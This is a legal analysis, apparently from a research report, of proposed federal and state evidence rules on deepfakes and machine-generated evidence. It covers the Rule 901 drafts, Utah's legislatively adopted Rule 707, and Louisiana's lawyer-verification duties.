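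Finally, Bellin's proposal would need a definition of AI. If that definition covered only systems that learn from data, a witness could still report the result of older DNA software without any hearsay objection.

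## Whether to change the authentication rule for deepfakes

People who want a deepfake rule adopted now think the sufficiency standard in Rule 901(a) suited a time when convincing forgeries were rare. That standard can oblige a judge to let the jury hear a recording that is probably fake. Grimm told Law360 in 2024 that fake evidence was not new, but that many more people could now make a convincing fake. When the committee decided that November to keep its deepfake rule in reserve, Ralph Losey, a lawyer who blogs about electronic evidence, was furious. In *WARNING* (Losey, 2024), he accused the members of thinking that deepfakes were "a fake problem."

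### Grimm and Grossman's shifting burden

In 2024, Grimm and Grossman proposed a Rule 901(c) that covered all computer-generated or other electronic evidence. Their first version required a challenger to show the judge that an item was more likely than not fabricated or altered, in whole or in part. The proponent could then get it admitted only by showing that its value as proof outweighed its prejudicial effect on the challenger.

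That reverses the usual test in Rule 403, under which the party who wants evidence excluded must show that the danger of prejudice *substantially* outweighs its value. Grimm and Grossman would have required the proponent to show that the value outweighs the danger. Their reasoning begins with current practice, in which the judge leaves the dispute to the jurors when both sides have some evidence about authenticity. The jurors must watch the video to decide whether it is authentic, and if they conclude that it is fake, they may still find it hard to forget. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) includes a discussion of research on how audiovisual evidence affects the people who decide cases.

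The balancing test was the weak part of the proposal. A judge who has found that a recording is probably fake has little left to balance, because a fake recording of a man making a threat proves nothing about him. The test also gives poor guidance on authenticity, since a more damning recording is both stronger proof if it is real and more prejudicial if it is fake. The word "altered" in the proposal would also have covered a photograph that someone had only cropped or brightened.

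Grimm and Grossman addressed some of this in a revised version, which required the challenger to show only that a jury reasonably could find that AI had fabricated or altered the item. A judge could accept that showing without deciding that the item was fake, so there was still something to weigh. *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025), a note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the committee's November 2024 meeting, describes Rule 901 as ripe for amendment because judges applying it might be unable to tell authentic evidence from fabricated evidence.

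The committee kept the shifting burden and dropped the balancing test. The first step of its working draft is close to the revised one, and the judge then asks only whether the item is more likely than not authentic. This is simpler, but it would admit an inflammatory video that the judge thinks is only 52 percent likely to be genuine. Grimm and Grossman's balancing test would let the judge exclude the video because of the harm it would do if it were fake. Rule 403 may not fill that gap, because several appeals courts require a judge applying it to assume that the evidence is true.

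Grimm and Grossman still want a rule on deepfakes. They and the Innocence Project were among five commenters who asked for one during the comment period on Rule 707, which does not deal with deepfakes. The Innocence Project feared that someone could alter surveillance footage to place an innocent person at a crime scene, and it compared this to planting contraband on a suspect.

### Delfino's proposal to let the judge decide

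Rebecca Delfino, a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, initially proposed a rule under which the judge, rather than the jury, would decide whether audiovisual evidence is authentic. The judge would then tell jurors to accept any evidence found authentic as genuine, and not to doubt it simply because deepfakes exist.

She worries that jurors may believe a fake, or that they may have heard so much about fakes that they disbelieve a real recording. Raising the standard for admission helps only with the first mistake. Her jury instruction deals with the second, and hers is the only one of these proposals to address the liar's dividend among jurors.

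The instruction also makes the proposal hard to adopt. Rule 104(e) preserves each party's right to give the jury evidence about the weight or credibility of whatever the judge admits. In *Crane v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a defendant could tell jurors how the police had obtained his confession even after the judge had ruled it voluntary. A recording can matter as much as a confession, and a judge who orders jurors to treat a recording as genuine may decide the case for them.

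Her argument also assumes that judges are better than jurors at telling real from fake. Capra partly agrees, because judges are "repeat players" who will see many of these disputes. But Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reprints an abstract that questions this ability in everyone involved, observing that the present system relies on people to distinguish genuine from synthetic media, or at least to notice when their judgment is failing. Moving the decision to a judge does not help if the judge cannot tell either.

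The committee took a middle course. Under its working draft, the judge decides whether the evidence is authentic, but only after the challenger has produced some evidence that it is not, and the jury may still disbelieve what the judge admits. Delfino, who submitted a suggestion to the committee in March 2025, had more success with the wording, as a report from her persuaded the members to limit the draft to generative AI.

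### Why the committee has held back

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules holds that the existing rules are adequate for now but that it should have a draft ready. In earlier memos, Capra argued for waiting because he had found no reported cases, so a new rule would have little use. He withdrew that argument in his April 2026 memo to the committee, which describes several such cases.

Capra had argued for publishing, saying the committee could withdraw the rule if courts had seen no trouble by the end of the comment period, as it had been prepared to do with Rule 707. The members still chose not to publish, partly because so few judges had reported a deepfake challenge.

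Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt, goes further than the committee and argues that courts will never need a special rule. In an essay that Capra reprinted for the members, Cheng reasons that people trust video because it used to be hard to fake. If faking becomes easy, jurors will trust video less and look instead to the witness who presents it. He adds that jurors also overrate eyewitnesses and their own ability to spot liars, and that generally no special evidence rule corrects for that.

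Capra answered that jurors will take years to adjust, and that deepfakes will fool some of them in the meantime. Even afterward, he argued, a general distrust of video would apply equally to real and fake footage, when the point of a trial is to tell them apart. He called the essay "nihilistic," which seems too harsh for cases like the tenant's. If she made the recording herself, the jury mainly has to decide whether to believe her, as Cheng says. Cheng's argument is weaker for footage that passed through several people before reaching court, because the witness who presents it may be honest but know little about it.

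Others point to tools that judges already have. Audrey Mitchell, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, notes that professional conduct rules forbid lawyers from raising claims without a basis in law and fact, and that judges can use standing orders to hold pretrial hearings on authenticity. Canada has so far relied on existing law. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that the country's guidance for judges treats unsupported claims of fakery with caution but does not let judges dismiss them without consideration. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), for example, an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected an unsupported claim that police body-camera footage had been manipulated.

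The strongest evidence that judges need more guidance comes from New York. In *Matter of M.S.* (2026), the state's highest court split four to three over videos that seemed to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The furniture in the videos matched the room, but the majority gave this little weight, reasoning that most fabricated videos borrow from real images of real places. It also pointed to the technical skill of someone who had held the files, and it ruled that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. Judge Singas, dissenting, called the deepfake claim "patently baseless" and quoted the committee's working draft as a better approach, although the committee had never approved or published it.

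A federal rule would not have bound that court, however, and an Iowa appeals court reached the result the committee wants without one. In *State v. Amyda* (2026), a defendant argued that a video of him committing sexual abuse might be a deepfake. The court upheld the video's admission because he had offered only conjecture. Capra conceded that this might count against an amendment, since the court had handled the question exactly as his draft would require.

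His better argument concerns a case the Iowa court did not face, in which the challenger has good evidence of fabrication. Under present law, the proponent still has to meet only the sufficiency standard, and has already done so. The challenger's evidence therefore has little effect on whether the jury sees the item. Of the draft's two steps, only the second would be hard for judges to take on their own.

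### The working draft, step by step

Under the draft, a party who merely claims that an item is a deepfake is not entitled to an inquiry. If that party produces actual evidence of fabrication, the item's proponent must meet a higher standard than usual.

In describing the second principle, Furman's May 2026 report mistakenly says that the "opponent" must prove authenticity under the higher standard. The opponent is the party challenging the evidence, and the draft rule puts that burden on the proponent. Capra's April memo makes the reverse mistake in one place, saying that the proponent must raise the deepfake challenge. The rule's text is clear in both documents.

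A party who claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item must present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication." This is the familiar sufficiency standard, now applied to the challenger.

The draft does not define what counts as evidence of fabrication. Capra's September 2026 proposal to list some signs in the explanatory note, including missing metadata (the hidden data about when and how a device made a file) and gaps in custody, would help. *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing case, provides examples of such signs. The judge found that the plaintiffs had submitted fake videos of a witness. She spoke in a monotone, did not pause where expected, and moved her mouth out of time with her words. A doctored still from a doorbell camera showed a man in color against a black-and-white background. The metadata of one video named an iPhone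 6, although the plaintiffs' account required a much newer model.

Capra described these as among the worst deepfakes ever. Better ones will have fewer visible flaws, so a file's history will matter more than its appearance. Lars Daniel, a digital forensics expert whose article Capra quotes, prefers to examine the phone or computer that holds the file. If a screenshot shows a threatening message but the phone's message database has no matching entry, the screenshot is probably fake.

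The list of signs needs careful wording, though. Daniel also reports that the vast majority of photographs that parties submit today carry no data about their origin. If missing data alone were enough, a party could challenge almost any genuine photograph.

Once the challenger has made the required showing, the judge may admit the item only if the proponent shows that it is "more likely than not authentic." The usual methods in Rule 901(b), such as testimony from a witness with knowledge, no longer automatically suffice. One of the committee's reasons for the higher standard is that jurors now find deepfakes harder to detect.

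Rule 902 lists self-authenticating items, which need no outside proof of authenticity. They include newspapers, sealed public records and records with a certificate from a qualified person. The draft applies to these items too, because otherwise a party could avoid it by attaching a certificate to a doubtful recording. The certificate would still be enough to authenticate the recording until the challenger produced evidence of fabrication.

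A challenger who plans to present evidence of fabrication must give reasonable notice before trial. Capra had considered leaving notice to the explanatory note, as the previous draft did, or setting a deadline such as 30 days. He rejected a fixed deadline because parties discover signs of fakery at different times, so exceptions would be too common for the deadline to mean much. The judge can excuse late notice, for instance when the other side first produces a video during the trial to contradict a witness. The party offering the recording has no matching duty because other rules already require that party to disclose it.

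Generative AI means a computer system that "emulates the structure and characteristics of input data" to create synthetic content, including images, video, audio and text. The quoted words come from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the definition does not depend on the order's legal force.

Delfino argued for limiting the rule to generative AI because the broader term would also cover harmless tools. A party might challenge a security video because someone had sharpened it with AI, or a transcript because software had generated it. A member of the Standing Committee asked whether other kinds of AI could also produce fakes. Capra answered that they could, but that standard tools detect such fakes more easily, and he preferred a rule that covers slightly too little.

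Neither fully addresses how hard it is to separate sharpening from generating. Some sharpening tools guess at missing detail, turning a blurred face into a clear one that no camera recorded. Daniel treats this as generation and thinks courts should never use it to identify anyone. It also seems to fit the draft's definition, so Delfino's example of a legitimate tool may be covered after all, depending on how the software works.

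The narrow definition creates a second difficulty for the challenger, who must offer evidence that generative AI in particular made the fake. Someone who knows he never said certain words usually doesn't know how a forger produced them. If the forger spliced together real recordings with ordinary editing software, the draft would not apply. The committee planned to ask its experts in October 2026 whether the draft should cover all AI.

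### The voice recording in numbers

In the earlier example, a tenant offers a recording from her phone in which her landlord seems to threaten to burn her car. Suppose that after hearing her testimony, the judge thinks the recording is 80 percent likely to be genuine, which is odds of four to one. The landlord then produces phone company records that show no call between them that evening. They might have talked through an app, so the records are not conclusive, but the judge thinks such a gap is six times as likely if the recording is fake as if it is genuine. The odds that it is genuine fall to four to six, a probability of 40 percent.

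Under present law, the judge may have to admit the recording, because another reasonable person who believed the tenant could put the chance that it is authentic above 50 percent, which is all the sufficiency standard requires. Under the working draft, the judge would first ask whether the phone records and the landlord's testimony could support a finding that generative AI fabricated the recording. If so, the judge would have to exclude it, because the judge's own estimate of 40 percent falls short of "more likely than not."

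The table assumes that reasonable jurors could disagree about the recording.

| Judge's estimate that it is genuine | Rule 901 today | Draft, if the landlord offers no evidence of fabrication | Draft, if he makes the required showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | Admit | Admit | Exclude |
| 60 percent | Admit | Admit | Admit |

Under the draft, a judge who doubts a recording must still admit it if the challenger has not produced evidence, so judges are not responsible for finding fakes on their own.

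If the judge's estimates are accurate, then out of ten recordings like this one, the draft's higher bar would keep out six fakes but also four genuine threats. Under the current rule, the jury would hear all ten and have to decide which were real. Whether the draft is an improvement depends on how well jurors would do that, and on whether losing a genuine recording does more damage than admitting a fake.

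The same rule would also apply to defendants in criminal cases, where it could do much more harm. Suppose a man accused of robbery offers a video that shows him in another city at the time, and the prosecution produces enough evidence of fabrication to trigger the second step. If the judge thinks the video is 40 percent likely to be genuine, the draft rule would exclude it, even though a 40 percent chance that he was in another city is ample reason to doubt his guilt. The defendant would have a serious argument that the rule violated his constitutional right to present a defense. In criminal cases, applying the second step only to the prosecution's evidence would avoid this problem.

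The outcome also depends on how the landlord says the recording was forged. If he claims that the tenant's brother imitated his voice, the draft does not apply, and the judge admits the recording at 40 percent. If he claims that the tenant cloned his voice with AI, the judge excludes it at the same 40 percent. The committee can defend the difference because AI has made one kind of forgery cheap and common, but a sensible lawyer would then always allege AI.

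### Whether a poor litigant could make the showing

If the rule required an expert at the first step of a challenge, it would protect mainly people with money. A tenant who lives paycheck to paycheck may not be able to afford an expert to examine a recording she disputes. NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025), an article for court administrators, warns that fees for forensic work rise sharply in high-profile cases.

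The draft does not require a challenger to present an expert. It requires enough evidence to support a finding, and under Rule 104(a) a judge deciding a preliminary question is not bound by most of the evidence rules. A challenger could therefore rely on a bank receipt that places her elsewhere, or a letter from an employer, without calling anyone to testify. The Federal Judicial Center asked judges what they would want from a challenger, and only about 3 percent of those who described a showing mentioned expert evidence. The most common answer was an affidavit or similar minimal evidence. About a third would have accepted a good argument, which is less than the draft requires.

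A harder problem is that the best evidence of fabrication is often on the other side's phone, and the draft gives the challenger no right to examine the device or obtain the original file. Brinsa argues that when a file's authenticity cannot be established from the file alone, "whoever holds its history wins." In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a defendant who claimed that wiretap recordings were fabricated asked to inspect the equipment that had captured them, and a federal court in California refused. Under the draft, someone in his position could need to inspect the equipment to make the required showing, but be refused the inspection until he had made it. A judge could avoid this by ordering the proponent to hand over the original file early in the case. The committee could recommend this in its note, which now places a pretrial duty only on the challenger.

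The second step raises the opposite worry, about a poor proponent. If the landlord can pay for an expert who finds something odd in the audio, the tenant has to persuade the judge that her recording is genuine, perhaps without an expert of her own. Under the current rule, her testimony would get it to the jury. Having the original file on her phone would help her, but many people delete files or change phones and keep only a copy they sent to a friend.

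An example from Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana, quoted in a news report that Capra reprinted, shows why courts cannot simply favor the tenant. Schlegel said his wife could clone his voice with cheap software and take a threatening message to any courthouse, and a judge there would sign a restraining order against him "every single time." Such hearings usually have no jury and often no lawyers. Changing what a jury may hear would do little there, although who must produce evidence first would still matter.

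### Whether an honest witness would still be enough

The committee says in its note that testimony from a witness with knowledge will not "ordinarily" prove that a challenged item is more likely than not authentic. The previous draft was harsher, stating that such testimony would not "necessarily, or even likely" do so. The reason given in both is that a witness may sincerely believe a deepfake is genuine.

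This is persuasive when the witness only recognizes a voice or a face. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), the parties to a settlement disputed a recorded phone call, and the defendant said the voice was a deepfake. A federal court in Virginia held a hearing and found the recording authentic because a witness knew the defendant's voice. Capra thought this standard too low because a good clone would deceive such a witness.

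If the tenant was on the call, she can testify that she heard the threat, that she recorded it, and that the recording matches what she remembers. A deepfake cannot have fooled her unless someone replaced the file later or called her with a cloned voice. The main other possibility is that she is lying, and judges have always had to decide whether witnesses are telling the truth.

The rule's text would allow the judge to believe her. It requires only that the recording be more likely than not authentic, and one credible witness can meet that standard. But the note treats all witnesses with knowledge alike, which could lead a cautious judge to think that her word can never be enough. The committee could fix this with a sentence that distinguishes people who saw or heard the event from people who only recognize someone in the recording.

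Without that distinction, the draft could make some true events impossible to prove. A woman who films an assault may have only her own account to corroborate the film, and the man who committed the assault has every reason to produce some evidence of fabrication. Under the present rules the jury would watch the film and decide whom to believe, but under a strict reading of the note it might hear her testimony without seeing the film.

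### Whether the rule would feed the liar's dividend

Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, the law professors who coined the term "liar's dividend," used it to describe public life, where a politician can dismiss a real recording as fake. In court, the benefit depends on what a party risks and could gain by making a baseless denial, and a new rule could change both.

One fear is that a formal procedure for deepfake challenges would encourage people to use it. A successful challenge now mostly wins the right to argue to the jury that a recording is fake, but under the draft it could get a genuine recording excluded. With that much greater advantage available, lawyers who had never thought of calling a video fake might begin to do so routinely.

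Requiring a challenger to make an initial showing is supposed to keep courts from spending effort on bare claims that evidence is fake. In a 2024 article, Capra wrote that a contention such as "it might be a deepfake" has to be "a nonevent." Courts now sometimes spend a good deal of effort on such claims. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man who sued a Las Vegas casino alleged that someone had inserted speech into the surveillance footage, and he pointed to a jolt lasting 2.44 seconds. The police submitted a sworn declaration, the casino's side submitted an expert's report, and the judge watched the footage privately before rejecting the claim. Capra thought a rule on what a challenger must show first would have helped the court. Such a rule might not have saved much work, though, because the judge would probably still have had to watch the footage to decide whether the jolt was evidence of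 fabrication.

The first step is also easier to meet than it appears, because a sworn denial may be enough. Suppose the landlord has no phone records and testifies only that he never said those words. Judges applying the sufficiency standard normally ask what a juror who believed the witness could find, not whether the witness is truthful. A juror who believed the landlord could conclude that the recording was fake, and might well infer that AI had made it, since few people can imitate a voice that well.

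If the landlord's sworn denial is enough to trigger the higher standard, any party willing to lie under oath can trigger it, and the first step will stop only vague claims. If it is not enough, an innocent person with no evidence beyond their own word will get no inquiry. The draft does not settle the question. The committee's statement that a "broad claim" of fakery is insufficient does not help much, since the landlord's denial is specific. The best answer may be to require something beyond the denial, however small, such as an inconsistency in the recording or a reason to think the tenant had the means to fake it. That would burden some honest people, but they would be no worse off than they are today, because the jury would still hear their denials.

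The draft's text does not address what lawyers may tell the jury. The committee relies instead on the powers that judges used against groundless attacks in *Peterson* and *Lee v. City of Troy*, but not every judge uses them. The trial court in *Amyda* let the defendant argue to the jury, without support, that the video was fake. In *Martinez*, the judge refused the inspection and told the defendant that he could argue fabrication to the jury. Capra called that "less than ideal," because a rule like his is meant to keep unsupported arguments about manipulation away from jurors.

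The draft would not clearly have changed either outcome. It determines when a judge must look into a claim of fabrication, and a party who fails the first step might still argue that the question is one of weight. A sentence in the rule could bar a party from suggesting to the jury that an item is a deepfake unless the party has made the required showing to the judge. This would be much less restrictive than Delfino's instruction, because a challenger with real evidence could still present it to the jury after losing before the judge. The sentence would also have to let the landlord testify that the voice is not his.

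## What state evidence committees and legislatures did

States can change their own evidence law without waiting for the federal committee, and at least five have considered doing so because of AI. Louisiana enacted new provisions in 2025 and Utah did so in 2026. Legislators in California and New York proposed others, and the Texas Supreme Court asked its advisers whether Texas needed any.

### Utah's committee decides to wait

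The Utah Supreme Court adopts the state's evidence rules with help from an advisory committee of judges, lawyers and law professors. Much of the committee's work is deciding whether to copy federal amendments. In November 2024 it considered recent federal changes to five rules, and it put Rule 801 aside until more federal case law appeared. The chair, Nicole Salazar-Hall, then told members that efforts were under way to make "expedited changes" to the federal rules to address AI, according to minutes reprinted in the Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2025).

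By January 2025 the Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee had its own drafts of Rules 707 and 901 to discuss. Its *Meeting Minutes* (2025) show that several members thought amendments might be premature and preferred to see what happened to the federal rules. Several also wanted to ask judges about their experience, so the committee arranged an informal poll.

The Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee's June 2025 papers reproduce answers to the poll from twenty appellate, district and juvenile court judges. None reported a deepfake, or an allegation of one, that the existing authentication rules could not easily handle, though seven of the nine appellate judges skipped that question or marked it as not applicable. Eight judges favored new treatment for deepfakes, four opposed it, and eight were unsure or had mixed views. Sixteen were comfortable waiting for the federal committee,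 including five of the eight who favored new treatment. One district judge suggested making deepfake evidence a felony instead of changing the rules.

These answers gave the committee a fair reason to wait on Rule 901. But the committee also held back Rule 707, even though none of the questions mentioned machine output. A judge who had never seen a deepfake might have answered differently if asked about police officers who present software results they cannot explain.

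At the June meeting, Dallas Young, a public defender, argued that the committee should be more proactive because AI was changing so quickly. Judge Coral Sanchez thought it better to wait. Sarah Carlquist, who also worked for a public defender's office, described a recent case in which a photograph of an alleged victim had no metadata. Further investigation showed that the picture came from the internet, and it never became evidence. She took this as a sign that the existing rules work. Her example is weaker for deepfakes, though, because a picture generated with AI for the case would have no original for investigators to find.

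Another member, David Billings, mentioned a lawyer whom the state's Court of Appeals had sanctioned over a filing that cited cases invented by AI. Neither draft rule would have addressed that problem, which concerns legal argument rather than evidence.

The committee settled the disagreement by forming a subcommittee, which included Young and Carlquist. In October 2025 the subcommittee was still monitoring the federal committee's progress. In January 2026 the Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence listed both drafts as "on hold pending FRE AI-amendments." The Rule 901 draft was therefore waiting on a federal committee that had decided to keep its own draft in reserve until courts needed it.

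### The Utah Legislature adopts Rule 707

The Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record no discussion of AI at the committee's next meeting, on February 10, 2026. The next day, Representative Melissa Ballard introduced House Joint Resolution 26 to add a Rule 707 to the state's evidence rules. The Utah Constitution allows the Legislature to amend the court's rules with the approval of two-thirds of the members of each house. The Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group that tracks bills, lists votes of 66 to 1 in the House and 27 to 0 in the Senate. The rule took effect with the Senate's vote on March 6.

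The most accessible accounts of the hearings are AI-written summaries on Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings. The site warns that they may contain mistakes, and one gets Ballard's first name wrong, so their details need some caution. In Citizen Portal's *Committee backs HJR 26 to set evidentiary standards for machine-generated evidence* (2026), the main witness is Stuart Young of the state attorney general's office, who made the same argument as Capra about parties avoiding Rule 702. The co-founder of a group that looks for exploited children also supported the resolution, saying that software helps investigators sort through large amounts of online material but should meet the standards that apply to human experts.

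An assistant state court administrator urged caution at both hearings because the court's own committee was already studying the question. He also warned of constitutional problems if the Legislature created evidence rules on its own. The provision that the resolution cites lets the Legislature *amend* rules that the court has adopted, but the court had not adopted a Rule 707. The resolution treats the new rule as an amendment to the Rules of Evidence as a whole. That is a natural reading of the provision, but a litigant could contest it.

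Utah's prosecutors supported a rule much like the one the US Justice Department opposed, possibly because they expected it to help them. Citizen Portal's *Senate Judiciary Committee advances measures on AI evidence, overdose protections* (2026) reports that Ballard told senators machine-generated evidence was difficult to use and the resolution would aid investigators. A representative of the state's prosecutors said much the same. Critics of the federal rule had feared this misreading, since Utah's text also allows admission "only if" the evidence meets certain requirements.

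### What Utah's rule covers

The Utah Legislature's *Joint Resolution Amending Rules of Evidence to Address Machine-Generated Evidence* (2026) follows the federal proposal, whose public comment period had just ended, but differs from it in important ways.

Utah defines machine-generated evidence as the product of a system that "autonomously processes data to generate an inference, prediction, classification, or conclusion." The federal proposal had no definition, and several commenters wanted it to distinguish machines that infer from machines that measure, as Utah's definition does. Utah's definition excludes emails and ordinary security footage, so a judge does not have to work out that no expert would be necessary.

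The rule also exempts a "simple scientific instrument," meaning a device that measures something and reports it without drawing an inference. The exemption adds nothing, because the first definition already excludes such a device's output from machine-generated evidence. The line between measuring and inferring will also not always be clear. A breath-alcohol machine measures how a sample absorbs light and calculates a concentration from that, so a lawyer could argue either that it only measures or that it draws an inference.

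Utah's rule also departs from the federal proposal in a way that may be accidental. The federal proposal applied to output that would be subject to Rule 702 if a *witness* testified to it, whereas Utah's rule applies if the conclusion would be subject to Rule 702(b) when testified to by an *expert*. Read literally, Utah's condition excludes very little, because Rule 702(b) governs any specialized opinion an expert gives. Suppose a doorbell camera's software labels a visitor as a person and not an animal. The federal proposal would not have applied, because any guard could testify to the same thing. Utah's rule might apply, because an expert in image analysis could testify to the classification. A sensible judge would probably read Utah's condition the same way as the federal one.

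The Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee complained in April 2026 that the new rule broke with the court's drafting conventions because it "largely spells out" Utah's Rule 702. The new rule's wording is closer to the federal Rule 702, which is stricter. Utah's Rule 702 requires an expert's proponent to make only a "threshold showing" of reliability, which the committee's note describes as a basic showing of "indicia of reliability." General acceptance of the method among the relevant experts also satisfies it. In 2024 the Utah Supreme Court followed its committee's advice not to adopt the latest federal amendment to Rule 702.

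The new Rule 707 requires that the output *be* the product of reliable principles and *reflect* a reliable application of them. It omits the word "threshold" and the route through general acceptance. In the robbery case, a human face examiner could therefore testify in a Utah court after a threshold showing, while a prosecutor who offered the program's match through an officer would have to prove more. By copying the federal requirements into a state with a different expert rule, the Legislature may have held software to a higher standard than experts, when the federal aim was to treat them alike. A judge could avoid this result by citing the rule's reference to Rule 702(b), which contains the threshold.

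Utah's rule does not require notice, disclosure to the other side, or an expert to explain the system to the judge. According to Citizen Portal's summary, Ballard promised "data-disclosure standards," but the rule contains none. It also has no explanatory note, so Utah has no equivalent of the questions about training data and independent testing that the federal committee suggests judges consider.

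### The court's next step

In April, members of Utah's advisory committee did not argue that the Legislature had been wrong about the gap in Rule 702. Salazar-Hall reminded them that they had delayed because most of the judges they surveyed suggested it, and the committee voted to ask the Supreme Court for direction. It was unclear how much the court could or would do. When the committee discussed another rule that the Legislature had changed that session, Judge Linda Jones doubted that the court would want to alter a legislative amendment. Salazar-Hall recalled that it had done so once, on a question of privilege.

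The Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for June 9 still listed Rule 707 as "going to Supreme Court for guidance" and Rule 901 as on hold. Rule 707 is in force in the meantime, but its wording no longer matches the federal draft it was modeled on. The federal redraft dropped "machine-generated" and "simple scientific instruments" about two months after Utah enacted them.

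### Louisiana puts the duty on lawyers

Louisiana changed what lawyers and parties must do before they offer evidence but kept its standard for admitting it. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 250* (2025) came from the Louisiana State Law Institute, the state's official law revision body. Its AI provisions take up a few lines of an eighteen-page act covering matters such as service of process and default judgments. The governor signed it on June 11, 2025, and it took effect on August 1, according to the history of the Louisiana Legislature's *HB178* (2025). An article on Mondaq (2025), a site that republishes law firms' articles, called it the first inclusive statewide framework for AI-generated evidence.

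Article 371 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure already barred lawyers from knowingly producing false evidence. The act adds that this includes evidence "artificially generated or altered by any means." It also requires lawyers to use "reasonable diligence" to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. A lawyer who should have discovered that an item was false or artificially manipulated, and who offers it without disclosing that fact, now violates the article and faces contempt and professional discipline, even if the lawyer did not know.

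Article 1551, on pretrial conferences, also requires a party with "reasonable suspicion" that the other side's exhibits are fake to raise the issue at a pretrial conference or at a hearing on the exhibits. A party that knows or has reason to know that its own exhibits are fake must disclose this. Neither duty applies to demonstrative exhibits, such as an animation that a lawyer uses to illustrate testimony.

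Suppose the tenant's harassment suit against her landlord were in a Louisiana court. Her lawyer would have to make some effort to check the recording of the threat, perhaps by looking at the original file on her phone. The landlord's lawyer would violate Article 1551 by waiting until the jury was present to claim the recording was fake. The judge would still decide whether to admit the recording under the ordinary authentication rule.

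The Louisiana approach avoids some of the trouble that federal drafters have had with definitions. The phrase "altered by any means" covers a recording spliced together with old editing software, which the federal draft on deepfakes would miss. "Reasonable suspicion" is also a lower standard than the showing in the federal draft, and a lower standard suits a duty to speak up better than a test for excluding evidence.

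But broad wording can cover harmless changes. The Louisiana State Law Institute's *Civil Code and Code of Civil Procedure Comment Updates* explain that Article 371 concerns AI that alters an item until it "no longer accurately reflects the original," or that generates evidence a party claims existed before the suit. Article 371 doesn't cover highlighting a sentence or enlarging part of a photograph, but it probably does cover sharpening a blurry face if the software invents detail.

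The act does not define reasonable diligence, and a lawyer with no forensic training may have little to rely on beyond the client's word. The duty to verify falls on lawyers, so it does not apply to people who represent themselves. Article 1551 does not specify what happens to a party who had a suspicion but did not raise it, and the conference it describes takes place only if the judge orders one. The articles govern civil procedure, so they do not apply to criminal trials, where a doctored video could send someone to prison.

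### Texas, California and New York

Texas was the first of these states to refer the question to its rule drafters. In the Texas Supreme Court's *Referral of Rules Issues* (2024), dated July 17, Chief Justice Nathan Hecht forwarded an interim report from a State Bar task force on AI. The task force had recommended potential changes to Evidence Rule 901, on authentication, and to Civil Rule 13, which holds lawyers responsible for what they sign. Hecht asked the court's advisory committee to consider whether such amendments were "necessary or desirable" and, if so, to draft them.

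The Texas Supreme Court Advisory Committee assigned the question to a subcommittee and took it up a month later. Its *SCAC Meeting Agenda* (2024) for August 16 included a memo on Rules 13 and 901 from a council of family lawyers, who deal with many disputes over texts and recordings between people who know each other well. The committee returned to AI on November 1. By March 2025 its papers included a memo on the federal evidence committee's report, so Texas too was following the federal work while considering its own. Pairing Rules 13 and 901 would have combined a lawyer's duty, as in Louisiana, with a rule on admitting evidence.

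Senate Bill 11 in the California legislature would have left any rulemaking to the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts. The bill would have required the council to review AI's effect on the admissibility of evidence by January 1, 2027. According to CalMatters, the council would also have had to develop any rules necessary to help judges assess claims that AI had generated or manipulated evidence. The council could have decided that no rule was necessary. Any rule it did adopt would have been limited, because California's evidence law is a statute that the council cannot override.

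The California bill passed the Assembly 79 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0 in September 2025, according to LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence technology*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on October 13, and the Legislature did not override the veto before the deadline the following March. He objected to a different provision from the one on evidence, which would have required companies to warn consumers about liability for using AI to copy someone's voice or likeness. Miller, in *Governor Nixes Bill Requiring Scrutiny of AI-Generated Evidence Impacts*, quotes his doubt that a warning would "dissuade wrongdoers." The veto is therefore not much of a sign that California opposes an evidence rule.

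New York's bills were the strictest of the group. Assembly Bill 8110 would have kept out evidence that AI had "created" or "processed" unless the proponent proved, with other admissible evidence, that the AI was reliable and accurate. JD Supra, which publishes articles by law firms, described a similar Senate bill and reported that neither bill had moved beyond introduction.

The New York bill's requirement of *independent admissible* evidence goes beyond the federal proposals, which would let a judge rely on material that a jury could not hear. A prosecutor with a facial-recognition match would need other proof admissible at trial, which in practice would often mean expert testimony.

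The word "processed" makes the bill very broad. Phones routinely use AI to adjust the color and focus of photographs, so the owner of an ordinary snapshot might have had to prove that the camera's software was accurate. The bill would also do little about a disputed deepfake. The tenant says her recording is genuine, so someone would have to decide whether AI created it before the bill's requirement could apply.

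### Whether the states agree

The five states chose quite different methods, and most of them concentrated on only one of the two problems.

| State | Approach | Evidence affected | Latest recorded position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, Rule 707 | Judge applies four reliability requirements | Machine output offered without an expert | In force since March 6, 2026 |
| Utah, Rule 901 | Wait for the federal rule | Deepfakes | On hold, June 2026 |
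| Louisiana | Lawyers verify; parties disclose and object early | Fabricated or altered evidence in civil cases | In force since August 1, 2025 |
| Texas | Committee studies Rules 13 and 901 | AI generally | Under study, March 2025 |
| California | Judicial Council reviews the issue and writes any necessary rules | Mainly claims of AI fabrication | Vetoed October 13, 2025 |
| New York | Proponent gives independent proof of accuracy | Anything AI created or processed | Not past introduction, 2024 |

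The federal committee's draft would raise the standard of proof for authenticating a suspected deepfake, but neither Utah nor Louisiana raised theirs. In *Matter of M.S.*, New York's highest court came closest to requiring more, but it did so by interpreting existing law.

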